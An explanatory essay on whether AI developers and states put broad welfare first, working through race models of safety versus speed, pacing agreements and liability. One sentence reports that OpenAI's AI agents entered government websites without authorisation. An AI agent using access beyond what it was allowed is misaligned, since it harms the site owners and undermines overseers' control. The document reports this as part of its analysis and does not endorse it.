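# Whether developers and states will put broad human welfare first in transformative technology

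## What it would mean to put broad human welfare first

A transformative technology is one that can affect living standards, military power or survival as much as industrialisation or nuclear weapons did. Its developer, which may be a firm, a laboratory or a state programme, decides how fast and how carefully to build it. Developers face pressure from customers, investors, voters and rivals, none of whom represent everyone the technology affects. People therefore disagree about whether developers can be expected to put broad human welfare first. Broad human welfare here means the wellbeing of everyone affected, including people who are not the developer's customers, citizens or allies.

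In November 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI system Claude, delayed training its next model. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, chief executive Dario Amodei said that the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January. The company would use the time to tighten security and improve the model's alignment, the match between what an AI system does and what people intend. Amodei called six weeks "substantial", because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had sold shares to the public eleven days earlier. As Anthropic describes it, then, a company with new shareholders gave up part of a short lead as a precaution. People could still dispute whether the delay put broad human welfare first. Six months might have been better for everybody, or the people whom the next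 model could help might have lost six weeks for nothing. Anthropic's financial accounts cannot settle the question, since most of the people with something at stake do not appear in them.

### Two gaps

The safety gap is the difference between the precaution a developer takes and the precaution that would be best for everyone exposed to the risk. If a five-month delay would have been best for everyone exposed, Anthropic's delay was about three and a half months too short. Some risk can be acceptable under this standard. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, count a system as responsibly developed if most people would find its risks tolerable given how severe the harm could be, and would also accept the evidence behind the risk estimates.

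The welfare gap is the difference between the uses a technology is developed for and the uses that would do most for broad human welfare. Closing the safety gap may do nothing to close the welfare gap, and vice versa. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), describes the permissive action link, a lock on some nuclear weapons that prevents launch or detonation until the operator enters a code. The lock narrows the safety gap, but whatever one thinks of deterrence, the weapon still does nothing to feed people or treat disease. An ordinary car with bad brakes has the opposite problem. It takes its owner to work and to the doctor, but it may kill a pedestrian.

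Askell and colleagues use Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault to explain external harm, which is harm to others that whoever causes it does not pay for. A driver who learns of the fault can buy another make next time, but a pedestrian hit by the car bought nothing from Volkswagen and so has no business to take elsewhere. Unless a court or regulator steps in, the company has less reason to protect the pedestrian than the driver.

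Public goods raise the same difficulty, but with benefits. A public good is something people can use without paying for it, and one person's use leaves no less for the next. Published safety research is nearly a pure public good because rivals can read it for free. The developer that funds the research collects nothing for this benefit to rivals, which economists call a spillover, so it tends to fund too little. Tsoy (2026) finds a milder version of this problem in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, which models a company that trains a language model and sells access to several competing firms. The company's safety work helps all of them, but the company may underinvest because access fees return only part of the value the work creates.

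### Two developers and one table

Races give developers a further reason to neglect broad welfare, because arriving first brings a large advantage. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that developers A and B have each finished a product and must choose between testing for three more months and launching now. The market is worth 100. They split it evenly if they launch together, but if one launches first, it takes 80 and leaves 20 for the other. Testing removes the risk of disaster, while each untested launch adds ten percentage points to it. A disaster would cost each developer 100 and everyone else 1,000 in total. The hazard is shared, since either developer can cause a disaster that harms both of them and outsiders. The entries are expected values, so a developer that launches alone gets 80 less a tenth of 100, or 70.

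| Choices | A | B | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both test | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| A launches, B tests | 70 | 10 | −100 | −20 |
| A tests, B launches | 10 | 70 | −100 | −20 |
| Both launch | 30 | 30 | −200 | −140 |

If B tests, A gets 70 by launching and 50 by testing. If B launches, A gets 30 by launching and 10 by testing. A therefore launches whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. The bottom row is the table's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no competitor can gain by changing only its own choice. It is also the worst row for the world, and both developers would prefer the top one.

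The calculation assumes that A and B care only about their own returns. Askell and colleagues make the same assumption about firms as a worst case, but they do not find it plausible and warn that treating companies as driven only by profit can help make them so.

Whether developers race depends heavily on the advantage of launching first. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) asserts that real AI development has the structure of this table: a developer that speeds up alone may capture the whole market, while any that hold back become obsolete. Askell and colleagues are more careful, noting that latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Some business scholars think these advantages often outweigh those of going first. If the split between leader and latecomer were 55 to 45 instead of 80 to 20, launching alone would yield 45, less than the 50 from joint testing,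 and testing against a rival that launches would yield 35, more than the 30 from launching too. Both developers would therefore test instead of racing.

Trust between A and B is enough to get both to test only if joint testing pays them more than joint launching. In the table it does, by 20 each. But if an immediate launch also brought in 25 of extra sales, both launching would pay each developer 55 and both testing would still pay 50, so even with perfect trust they would agree to launch. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses payoffs with this ordering, with two careless developers earning 2 each per round and two careful ones earning 1 each. Joint care becomes better for the developers only once the risk that a careless developer brings on itself passes about 13 per cent, a threshold that losses to outsiders do not affect.

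### The impartial benchmark

Based on the last column, someone who counted everybody's interests equally would choose joint testing, but they would not always choose delay. Amodei (2026) mentions in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and the total has to include people like his father. If having the technology three months sooner were worth more than 120 to everyone else, an impartial person would prefer that one of the two developers launch early.

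The benchmark is hard to apply. Adding up a column treats a unit of gain as worth the same to a shareholder and to a subsistence farmer, which is false if the units are money. People disagree about how much weight to give future generations, and about whether an irreversible catastrophe deserves more weight than its probability times the harm it would do. Nobody knows the true value of the ten-percentage-point figure either. In practice, the benchmark is more useful for judging the direction of a developer's error than its size.

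It does not require developers to be selfless, however. A's launch adds 20 to its own return and takes 100 from everyone else, whatever B does. If A counted more than a fifth of that loss as its own, it would test instead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a formal study of two competing AI firms, similarly finds that the firms could more easily sustain pacing, the deliberate slowing of capability so that safety work can keep up, if they counted any of society's losses as their own.

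### How to tell whether an institution puts welfare first

Asking a developer about its priorities is a poor way to learn them. In the table, A does better when B tests, whether A means to test or to launch, so a developer planning to cut corners has as much reason to promise care as one that will keep its word. Even a developer that promises sincerely, and would much rather see both test, will launch if it expects its rival to. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on pledges they had made to the American government in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The average was 53 per cent, and only 17 per cent for protecting model weights, the stored numbers that make up a trained AI system. They counted only what companies had published, so some of the zeros may reflect secrecy rather than neglect, but a pledge that outsiders can't check is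 still weak evidence.

Three tests do better.

One sign of a developer's priorities is how it uses its money, staff and computing power. Anthropic used its delay to move technical employees to safety, security and alignment, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and that is a real commitment of resources. But plenty of safety spending is ordinary quality control. In Tsoy's example, a travel agency will pay to fix a chatbot that gives customers bad legal advice, because the mistakes damage the agency's own reputation. A more telling sign is how much a developer spends on protecting people who will never buy from it and, for the welfare gap, on uses that those people need.

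The best evidence of whether a developer or state puts welfare first is what it does when welfare conflicts with its own advantage, since a safe choice that is also profitable reveals nothing about priorities. Anthropic's delay is moderately informative. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from techtrenches.dev, notes that the company's share prospectus had already warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors, which suggests a real sacrifice. It also objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. The shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, but an index provider was adding the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise is weak evidence either way. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, offers a somewhat clearer case, because a withheld product is easier to observe than a postponed start.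 *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar". But OpenAI had just disclosed that its AI agents had entered government websites without authorisation, so by then releasing the model might have hurt the company more than delaying it.

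States face this test too. Stafford and colleagues recount that President Eisenhower let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons without his order if Soviet forces invaded, although he knew this raised the risk of unintended nuclear war.

**What results.** In the end, what matters is who lives better and who gets hurt. A single outcome can mislead, though, because bad gambles sometimes succeed. Some of the physicists who built the atomic bomb worried until the first test, in 1945, that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. It didn't, but that doesn't show that going ahead was right given what they knew, or that the next such gamble will turn out well. Results become good evidence only over many decisions, and they come late, so the tests of money and conduct are needed too.

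### The answers people give

Most people who answer the larger question are in effect arguing about which numbers in the table are wrong, or about who should choose.

Some hold that the table is roughly right because competition overrides good intentions. Miles Brundage argues this in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. He notes that AI companies sometimes used to hold finished models for many months before release, but now give outside testers days or weeks. He also notes that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allow weaker safeguards if rivals weaken theirs. He concedes that better testing methods could explain some of the speed, but says companies should then be catching more faults before release, and he does not think they are. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps doubts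 that slower development is safer when states are competing. She thinks a long, opaque approach to powerful AI invites miscalculation, and that a faster, more open one might be more stable.

Amodei is the best-known proponent of the view that markets and reputation reward safety. If the response of customers, recruits and the press were worth more than 20 in total to a developer that tested, both developers in the table would test. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that when new recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take much more interest in the practice. He calls this effect a "Race to the Top", but grants that a commercial race to the bottom is also real and that a company in the lead speeds up the whole field. Tsoy's model partly supports the view that markets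 reward safety. In the model, competition generally leads firms that buy access to a language model to invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profit. However, the model covers only everyday errors, such as toxic language or bad advice, and leaves out catastrophes.

Another view is that states correct firms' behavior. A charge of more than 20 on every untested launch would also make testing the better choice for both developers, and some firms ask for something similar. Askell and colleagues report that Microsoft called for regulation that would require companies, including itself, to invest in reducing the risks of facial recognition.

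But if A and B are rival governments, there is nobody above them to levy the charge. This is the case for thinking that states are themselves the worst racers, and the nuclear arms race is the standard example. Alberto comes close to this position in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, where he contrasts a fearful industry with fearless governments. He notes that when the heads of the leading American AI companies backed a slowdown in September 2026, President Trump refused on the ground that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold China back.

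The remaining answer is that the outcome depends on who controls the institutions, public or private. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous and thinks that regulation can change them. He objects to letting the industry police itself, and in particular to entrusting so much to the head of the company currently winning the race. On this view, how well a charge on untested launches works depends on who sets it, and a regulator that relied on A and B for staff and advice might well set it at zero.

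## How racing for first place lowers safety

Developers A and B could only test or launch, but real developers choose how careful to be, so a race can gradually reduce precautions without anyone abandoning them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, models how far this might go. It appeared in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016, and many later models of AI races build on it.

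### The 2013 model

Suppose n developers compete to build a powerful AI first. Each has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow development, so each developer's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Only the winner's system runs, so the losers' precautions don't affect the outcome.

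Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a developer does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The gap between the least and most capable developers possible is μ, so a larger μ makes capability matter more relative to cutting corners. If μ is 1.5, a developer that drops every precaution gains one point, which is two-thirds of that gap.

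What developers do depends on what they know. Suppose first that no developer knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when groups knew their own resources but had little idea how hard AI would be to build. In this case, all n developers choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

Now let one of them trim its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the expected gain is εse/μ. Against that, its own system has become more dangerous by ε, which matters only if it wins, so the expected cost is ε/n. In a Nash equilibrium gain and cost are equal:

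se/μ = 1/n, and therefore s = μ/(en)

This holds when μ is below en. When μ is en or more, everyone chooses total safety. The risk of disaster is 1 − s.

With two developers, μ = 1.5 and e = 1, safety is 0.75 and the risk is 25 per cent. If a developer cut its safety by another 0.03, its chance of winning would rise by 0.02. The expected gain of 0.015 would equal the expected loss from the added danger, so the developer has no reason to make the cut.

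Neither developer gains from this risk. If both chose total safety, each would win half the time, for an expected payoff of 0.5, compared with 0.375 in equilibrium. Delay does no harm in this model, so the whole 25 per cent risk counts as a safety gap. This assumption makes developers look worse than they would in reality, where people can lose a lot by waiting.

### What rivals know about each other

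Suppose instead that each developer knows its own capability x but nobody else's. A weak developer rarely wins, so a small cut in safety raises its chances by a large proportion, and it takes less care than a strong one. If s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability, a developer that trims its safety by ε overtakes rivals up to ε/(1 − s′) more capable than itself. Balancing the extra wins against the extra danger gives es(n − 1) = x(1 − s′), and the solution is

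s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

For two developers with enmity e = 1, each developer's safety level is half its capability. A developer with the highest possible capability, 1.5, chooses a safety level of 0.75, the same as it would if it didn't know its own capability. Less capable developers choose lower levels. The winner's capability averages 1, so its safety level averages 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. In general, for n developers with a maximum possible capability of μ, the risk is 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)), as long as μ is no larger than en − e + 1.

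If developers know each other's capabilities, the leader can be as careful as its lead allows. If it leads by Δ and chooses safety s, the runner-up would have to lower its own safety to s − Δ to draw level. The runner-up's expected payoff from overtaking would then be s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s for staying behind. These are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level of safety, or 1 if its lead is larger than e. With two developers and e = 1, the lead averages 0.5. Average safety is slightly lower because safety cannot exceed 1 even when the lead does, so the risk is about 52 per cent.

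These are the disaster risks with μ at 1.5 throughout:

| | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five developers, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two developers, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

Going from two developers to five lowers safety most when developers know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. Each developer now wins one race in five, so its own safety level matters only one time in five, while cutting safety by ε still raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Safety drops from 0.75 to 0.3. With private information, each developer takes precautions equal to a fifth of its capability instead of half. This is offset slightly because the best of five developers is usually more capable than the best of two. With public information, the additional developers shorten the average lead from 0.5 to 0.25.

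Halving enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 removes the risk entirely when nobody has information, because the formula gives a safety level of 1.5 and the maximum is 1. With public information, a given lead supports twice as much safety, up to that maximum. Risk falls less with private information. As developers grow more careful, their safety rises faster with capability and their scores bunch together. A developer who cuts safety by 0.01 can then overtake any rival up to 0.03 more capable, compared with 0.02 at e = 1. Beating a rival matters half as much, but each cut beats more rivals, so private information ends up riskier than public information.

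Adding competitors can lower the risk. If capability matters a great deal, say μ = 5 with e = 0.5, the risk under private information is 3 per cent with two developers and about 1.3 per cent with five. This is because only weak developers cut corners on safety in that case, and the most capable of five developers is seldom weak.

The finding that knowledge is dangerous depends on the assumption that the top score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the race, so that a lead raises the odds of winning without guaranteeing it. With public information, rivals who learn that they are far apart take more care, and rivals who learn that they are close cut corners. The second effect outweighs the first only when enmity is high and small leads are close to decisive. In the plotted case, public information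 is safer than private information until a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 per cent of the time. Complete ignorance remains at least as safe as private information, but this is hard to turn into advice because developers can hardly avoid knowing their own capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can get in the way of the trust that an agreement needs.

Emery-Xu and colleagues offer the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 as an example of close rivals learning their relative positions. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority. He reversed this after the launch, and the United States put a satellite in orbit four months later, following a failed attempt in December. The episode is decent evidence that such news makes people hurry, but weaker evidence about whether they took fewer precautions.

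### Splitting the prize from the shared hazard

A developer that speeds up improves its own odds of winning but adds to a danger that its rivals share. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) aims to separate these effects. It models three AI developers through a "takeoff period", which runs from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research, with safety fixed at 5 per cent. A catastrophe at any developer wipes out the stakes of all three. If none happens, finishing a year ahead of two level rivals raises a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize from a third to 55 per cent. Delay lets safety knowledge build up before the systems get more dangerous, but it also prolongs exposure to the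 systems already running.

Gan calculates how much an extra month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard, roughly the sum of the monthly risks, before a developer would accept it. Under a common rule that sets one research share for all three developers to maximise their joint payoff, the required reduction is 0.25 per cent. One of them wins the prize at any pace, so the month only postpones their returns. A developer choosing alone bears just a third of the hazard that its own system adds, so the reduction must be three times as large, 0.75 per cent, to offset the same postponement. The month would also worsen its odds of winning the prize, which adds 7.5 percentage points. A racing developer therefore requires a reduction of about 8.3 per cent, 33 times that required under the common rule. The formula for a racing developer's required reduction is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number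 of developers, r the monthly discount rate, κ the rate at which a month's lead improves the odds (0.075) and π the prize's share of the industry's value (0.5).

With these inputs, the racing developers finish in 18 months, with a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule they take 69 months, and the probability is 5.8 per cent. The rule lowers the risk by limiting capability research to 0.06 per cent of computing power, and developers finish the work only because computing power doubles every six months. If a rule could delay arrival by no more than a year, the probability of catastrophe would still be 47 per cent.

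Gan removes the forces one at a time to see what each contributes. He removes the contest by awarding the prize by lottery. He removes the other force, which he calls the hazard externality, by making each developer fully account for the hazard that its own research adds.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 75% |
| Contest removed | 0.33% | 12% |
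| Hazard externality removed | 3.1% | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule if it is done first, but only 39 per cent if the hazard externality has already been removed. The average is 65 per cent. The order matters because the two forces multiply. A developer that counts only a third of the hazard gives every private gain from speed, including better odds of the prize, three times as much weight relative to the hazard. Removing either force first closes most of the gap, so there is no single correct figure for how much of it the prize causes.

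The figures of 18 months, 75 per cent and three companies come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. It gave them "for the sake of example", not as estimates of real risk. Gan also assumes that racing developers put half their computing power into capability research, then picks the value of κ that produces this split. The calculation therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for developers to race at that speed under that much danger, but it cannot show that real developers are racing for a prize.

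No value of κ works if the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months. The same total risk then falls in fewer months, so each month at a given level is more dangerous and hurrying through looks less reckless. If κ keeps its old value, developers race at the maximum the model allows, 95 per cent of computing power. The fit also fails if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 per cent, because the discount rate and the hazard externality then push developers past the assumed speed even without a prize. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 per cent, but argues that the probability for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than a general estimate. At 25 per cent, his cautious case, the contest accounts for 69 per cent of the gap if removed first, 20 per cent if removed second and 44 per cent on average. If the danger is moderate, then, more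 of the blame belongs to developers ignoring their rivals' losses.

The common rule also differs from the impartial benchmark, because it is based on the three developers' joint payoff and leaves out their customers and everyone else a catastrophe would hurt.

The direction of the results is more useful than their size. In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe is 53 per cent when two developers race, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four. These figures assume that the industry's total hazard at any given pace stays constant as developers join. If each newcomer instead adds its own full hazard, individual developers may slow down, but total risk still rises with each additional developer, from one to five. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that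 can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In its model, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they shift more of the pool from safety to speed.

If every developer published its capability findings immediately, all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. Each developer's research would advance all of them equally, so nobody could get ahead, and each would weigh the whole hazard against its own gain. This is consistent with the 2013 model, in which evenly matched rivals who know each other's capabilities take no precautions at all. Those rivals don't share their findings, so the smallest cut in safety wins the race, an advantage that sharing would remove. Publication would be less effective in practice, because releases come late, developers keep some work private, and foreign competitors can read the rest.

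Restraint by one developer reduces the risk much less than the common rule does. If only one of the three slows to 0.06 per cent, the other two slow from 50 to 35 per cent and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, a reduction about a quarter as large as the common rule achieves. Without enforcement, developers would not keep a promise to hold the slower pace, since each would gain by speeding up again. Agreements that audit safety but do not limit speed, like the White House Accord of September 2026, do not change that incentive.

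### Whether safety has to cost speed

All this assumes that safety precautions slow development. In the 2013 model, each unit of added safety reduces speed by one unit. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models rival governments, describes safety as a tax on capability. It assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and that pausing carries none. Neither model measures how much real precautions slow development.

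In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI policy, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that some measures reduce risk without meaningfully slowing innovation. The AI Futures Project, which wants AI to slow down, expects most research to mix safety with capability so thoroughly that a regulator would struggle to tell them apart.

Suppose that, in the 2013 model, half the effort that goes into safety also improves the product, so that each unit of safety reduces speed by only half a unit. The score becomes c − s/2, which has the same effect as doubling μ. With two developers and e = 1, the risk falls from 25 per cent to zero with no information, from 50 to 15 per cent with private information, and from 52 to 30 per cent with public information. If safety work improved the product as much as it slowed development, safety would no longer affect the score and every developer would choose total safety.

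Some safety work is profitable, including the chatbot repairs in Tsoy's example, and developers do it whether or not they are racing. A race threatens the precautions that are not profitable, such as holding a finished model back for another three months of testing. It makes sense to read s as covering only these precautions, and for them the assumption is reasonable almost by definition. The dispute is then about how much danger the profitable work leaves. If it removes nearly all the danger, racing does little harm.

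Developers may also choose the wrong safety measures. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, warns that a developer under pressure from staff, regulators or the public will choose whatever measures satisfy them, which may not be the ones that reduce risk most for the money. A precaution can then slow development and add little safety, a possibility that neither the 2013 model nor Gan's includes.

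A safety breakthrough may not reduce the danger, even when it works. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes one that makes every system safer, after which companies take more risks to outdo each other until their products are as dangerous as before. The same thing happens in the 2013 model if a breakthrough adds 0.2 to every developer's safety without slowing anyone down. Each developer still gains by cutting the precautions that slow it down until its total safety falls to μ/(en). With two developers and e = 1, that level is 0.75 both before and after the breakthrough, so they cut their own precautions from 0.75 to 0.55 and the risk stays at 25 per cent.

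Unlike the one in the previous example, this breakthrough doesn't change how much developers must give up for further safety. It starts to help only when they have no precautions left to cut. Five developers start with precautions of just 0.3, so any breakthrough worth more than 0.3 lowers the risk. Modeling Cooperation reaches the same odd conclusion, that safety research may do the most good when developers care least about safety.

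In Gan's model, extra speed cancels less of the gain from safety research. Making that research 25 per cent more productive would cut the risk from 75 to 63 per cent if developers kept to their original speed, but they speed up, and the risk is 66 per cent. If each developer must spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety, the risk falls to 53.6 per cent when they race and to 4.1 per cent when they also follow a common rule on speed. Safety work therefore helps a good deal in his model, but it is no substitute for a slower pace.

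### Who a disaster ruins

In these models, a disaster ruins every competitor equally. But *To regulate or not* (2019), another model of an AI race, puts the risk on the developer that ignores safety procedures, and *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* likewise gave its participants only a private risk. Private risk is closer to ordinary business failure, and it changes the incentives.

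The risk of disaster falls if a disaster destroys only the developer that caused it and leaves the prize to its rival. With two developers, μ = 1.5, e = 1 and no information, a developer that loses the race then gets 1 if the winner fails, which happens with probability 1 − s. Winning is therefore worth only s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1 more than losing. Setting (2s − 1)/μ equal to 1/2 gives s = 0.875, so the risk halves to 12.5 per cent.

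The risk rises instead if the loser's system can also cause a shared disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues model this by making safety depend on both competitors' precautions, as it would if each ran dangerous tests during the race. If the two count equally, with the other numbers unchanged and no luck in the race, safety falls to 0.375 and the risk rises from 25 to 62.5 per cent. This happens because each developer bears all of the lost speed from its own precautions but controls only half of the danger.

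Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the threat of a disaster, however terrible, won't frighten everyone into caution. In Tan's model, two competitors choose when to deploy AGI, and the one that waits suffers just as much if the other's system fails. The harm from a catastrophe therefore cancels out when a competitor compares deploying with waiting, however large it is. Tan finds a "suicide region" in which competitors deploy although they expect to lose by it, and the region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms also race at an expected loss once the market is crowded enough. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit them whether they took part or not, so "they may as well participate and hope to be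 the one that wins".

The 2013 model implies the opposite about the size of the disaster. Enmity (e) in that model measures how bad a rival's success is compared with a disaster, so doubling the distance between winning and disaster halves e. This is the move from the first row of the risk table to the third, and it makes everyone safer. The results differ because the competitors have different choices. Developers in the 2013 model can make their own system safer and stay in the race, and they put more effort into safety when more is at stake. Tan's competitors can only deploy or let someone else do so. His result also depends on the runner-up getting almost nothing, which is doubtful if latecomers can copy the leader. It fits best at the very end of a close race, when there is no time left to improve the system and a rival is about to launch.

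Tan proposes making developers legally liable for catastrophes they cause. In his two-player race, competitors stop deploying at an expected loss if whoever causes the catastrophe owes twice the loss each player suffers. Sharing the prize can have the same effect. No court could collect damages after an extinction, but Tan replies that lesser disasters come from the same alignment failures, so fear of paying for one of those would still deter a careless launch. But liability beyond the value of a developer's assets adds no deterrence, because the developer couldn't pay it.

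## When rivals can slow down together

Developers in the 2013 model choose their precautions once and cannot respond to their rivals. Real developers watch each other for years and can speed up or slow down in response. They also have a selfish reason to hold back, since a disaster that ruins everyone would end their profits. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh published *Cooperating against Catastrophe* soon after AI executives backed a slowdown in September 2026. It examines whether firms that care only about profit would keep to a slowdown without a government to enforce it.

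### Two firms and a rising threshold

Each of two firms chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. A firm that races for a year adds one unit of capability. A safety threshold, which stands for progress in alignment research and in society's preparedness, rises at a constant rate g, more slowly than a racing firm's capability. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can strike at any moment. The hazard, or the rate at which disasters arrive, depends on how far that firm is above the threshold and never falls as the distance grows. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

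A firm's profit grows at a rate α with each unit of its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with each unit of its rival's. Suppose g = 0.5, α = 0.5 and β = 0.3. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows at 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 a year. If both pace, which here means moving at the threshold's speed, g, they advance half as fast and each firm's profit grows at 0.1 a year. Joint pacing lowers each firm's profit growth by 0.1 a year but removes the risk.

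A constant hazard lowers the value of future profits just as a higher interest rate would. If firms discount the future at rate r, joint racing is worth 1/(r − 0.2 + hazard) times a firm's current annual profit, and joint pacing is worth 1/(r − 0.1) times. Pacing is worth at least as much whenever the hazard is 0.1 or more, which means a chance of disaster of about 9.5 per cent in a year. The general condition is

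effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The effective hazard is the constant hazard at which racing from the threshold would have the same value as it does under the actual, changing hazard.

### Why both firms might race anyway

Suppose the hazard is 0.15 and r is 0.3. Both firms may race even though joint pacing is worth 5 times current annual profit to each firm and joint racing is worth only 4 times.

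If firms A and B are level and A slows down while B races, B's capability alone sets the hazard, so A loses profit without making anything safer. (In Gan's model, one developer's restraint helped a little because each developer added its own hazard.) A firm that is ahead can keep the world safe until its rival catches up by holding at the threshold, but it gives up growth at a rate of (1 − g)α, or 0.25, which is more than avoiding a hazard of 0.15 is worth. A firm that expects its rival to race whatever happens is therefore right to race too.

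Above 0.25, a leader gains by holding back for a while even against a rival that never will, so racing from every position is no longer an equilibrium. The model therefore has three regions, shown here for the same values:

| Effective hazard per year | Chance of disaster in a year | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | Below 9.5% | Racing only |
| 0.10 to 0.25 | 9.5% to 22% | Racing or pacing |
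| Above 0.25 | Above 22% | Pacing only |

The middle region has a width of (1 − g)β, which is how much more each firm gains by slowing down with its rival than by slowing down alone.

In the middle region, the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. They can secure the better outcome if each paces as long as the other does and threatens to race forever once either has raced. The threat is credible because racing is the best reply to a rival that races.

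The firms' starting point also matters, because systems already above the threshold stay dangerous during a pause until safety catches up. With a constant hazard of 0.15, two equally advanced firms that have raced beyond the threshold for up to about a year would stop and wait about as long for safety to catch up. If they have raced for longer, they keep racing, because waiting would mean too much lost growth and continued danger. Firms that delay an agreement may therefore no longer want one.

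Faster safety research makes restraint easier, because firms that keep pace with it give up less growth. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, one cutoff falls from 0.10 to 0.04 and the other from 0.25 to 0.10. This is more encouraging than the static model, in which a safety breakthrough could lead developers to drop other precautions. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

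### Hidden progress

The analysis so far assumes that each firm sees the other's capability immediately, but AI companies use models internally before releasing them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it, during which rivals can't see it. A firm that secretly races during a one-year lag gains half a unit of capability on a pacing rival, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races.

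With the values used above and a hazard of 0.15, the threat to race sustains pacing if the lag is at most about 22 months. At a hazard of 0.11, the limit is only four months, because pacing is barely better than racing and even a small secret lead makes it worthwhile to break the pace. Below 0.10, firms won't pace however short the lag is, and above 0.25, they can pace however long it is.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* concludes that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. An outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, could shorten or remove the lag before rivals learn of that progress if it had access to a company's unreleased models.

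### Stopping for good

A pause is easy to reverse. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) instead studies permanent stops, with two firms advancing at full speed until each decides to quit for good. In that case, the hazard comes from advancing the technology rather than from using it, so it disappears once both firms have stopped.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither continues past a definite point. With the same kind of profits as above and a steadily rising hazard, both stop when the hazard reaches α. At that level a firm would stop even if it were the last one going, so each can stop first, knowing that its rival will see this and follow. This is still late, because with α at 0.5 the chance of disaster in a year is 39 per cent. If β is 0.3 and the two firms could commit to a common date, they would stop when the hazard reached α − β, or 0.2.

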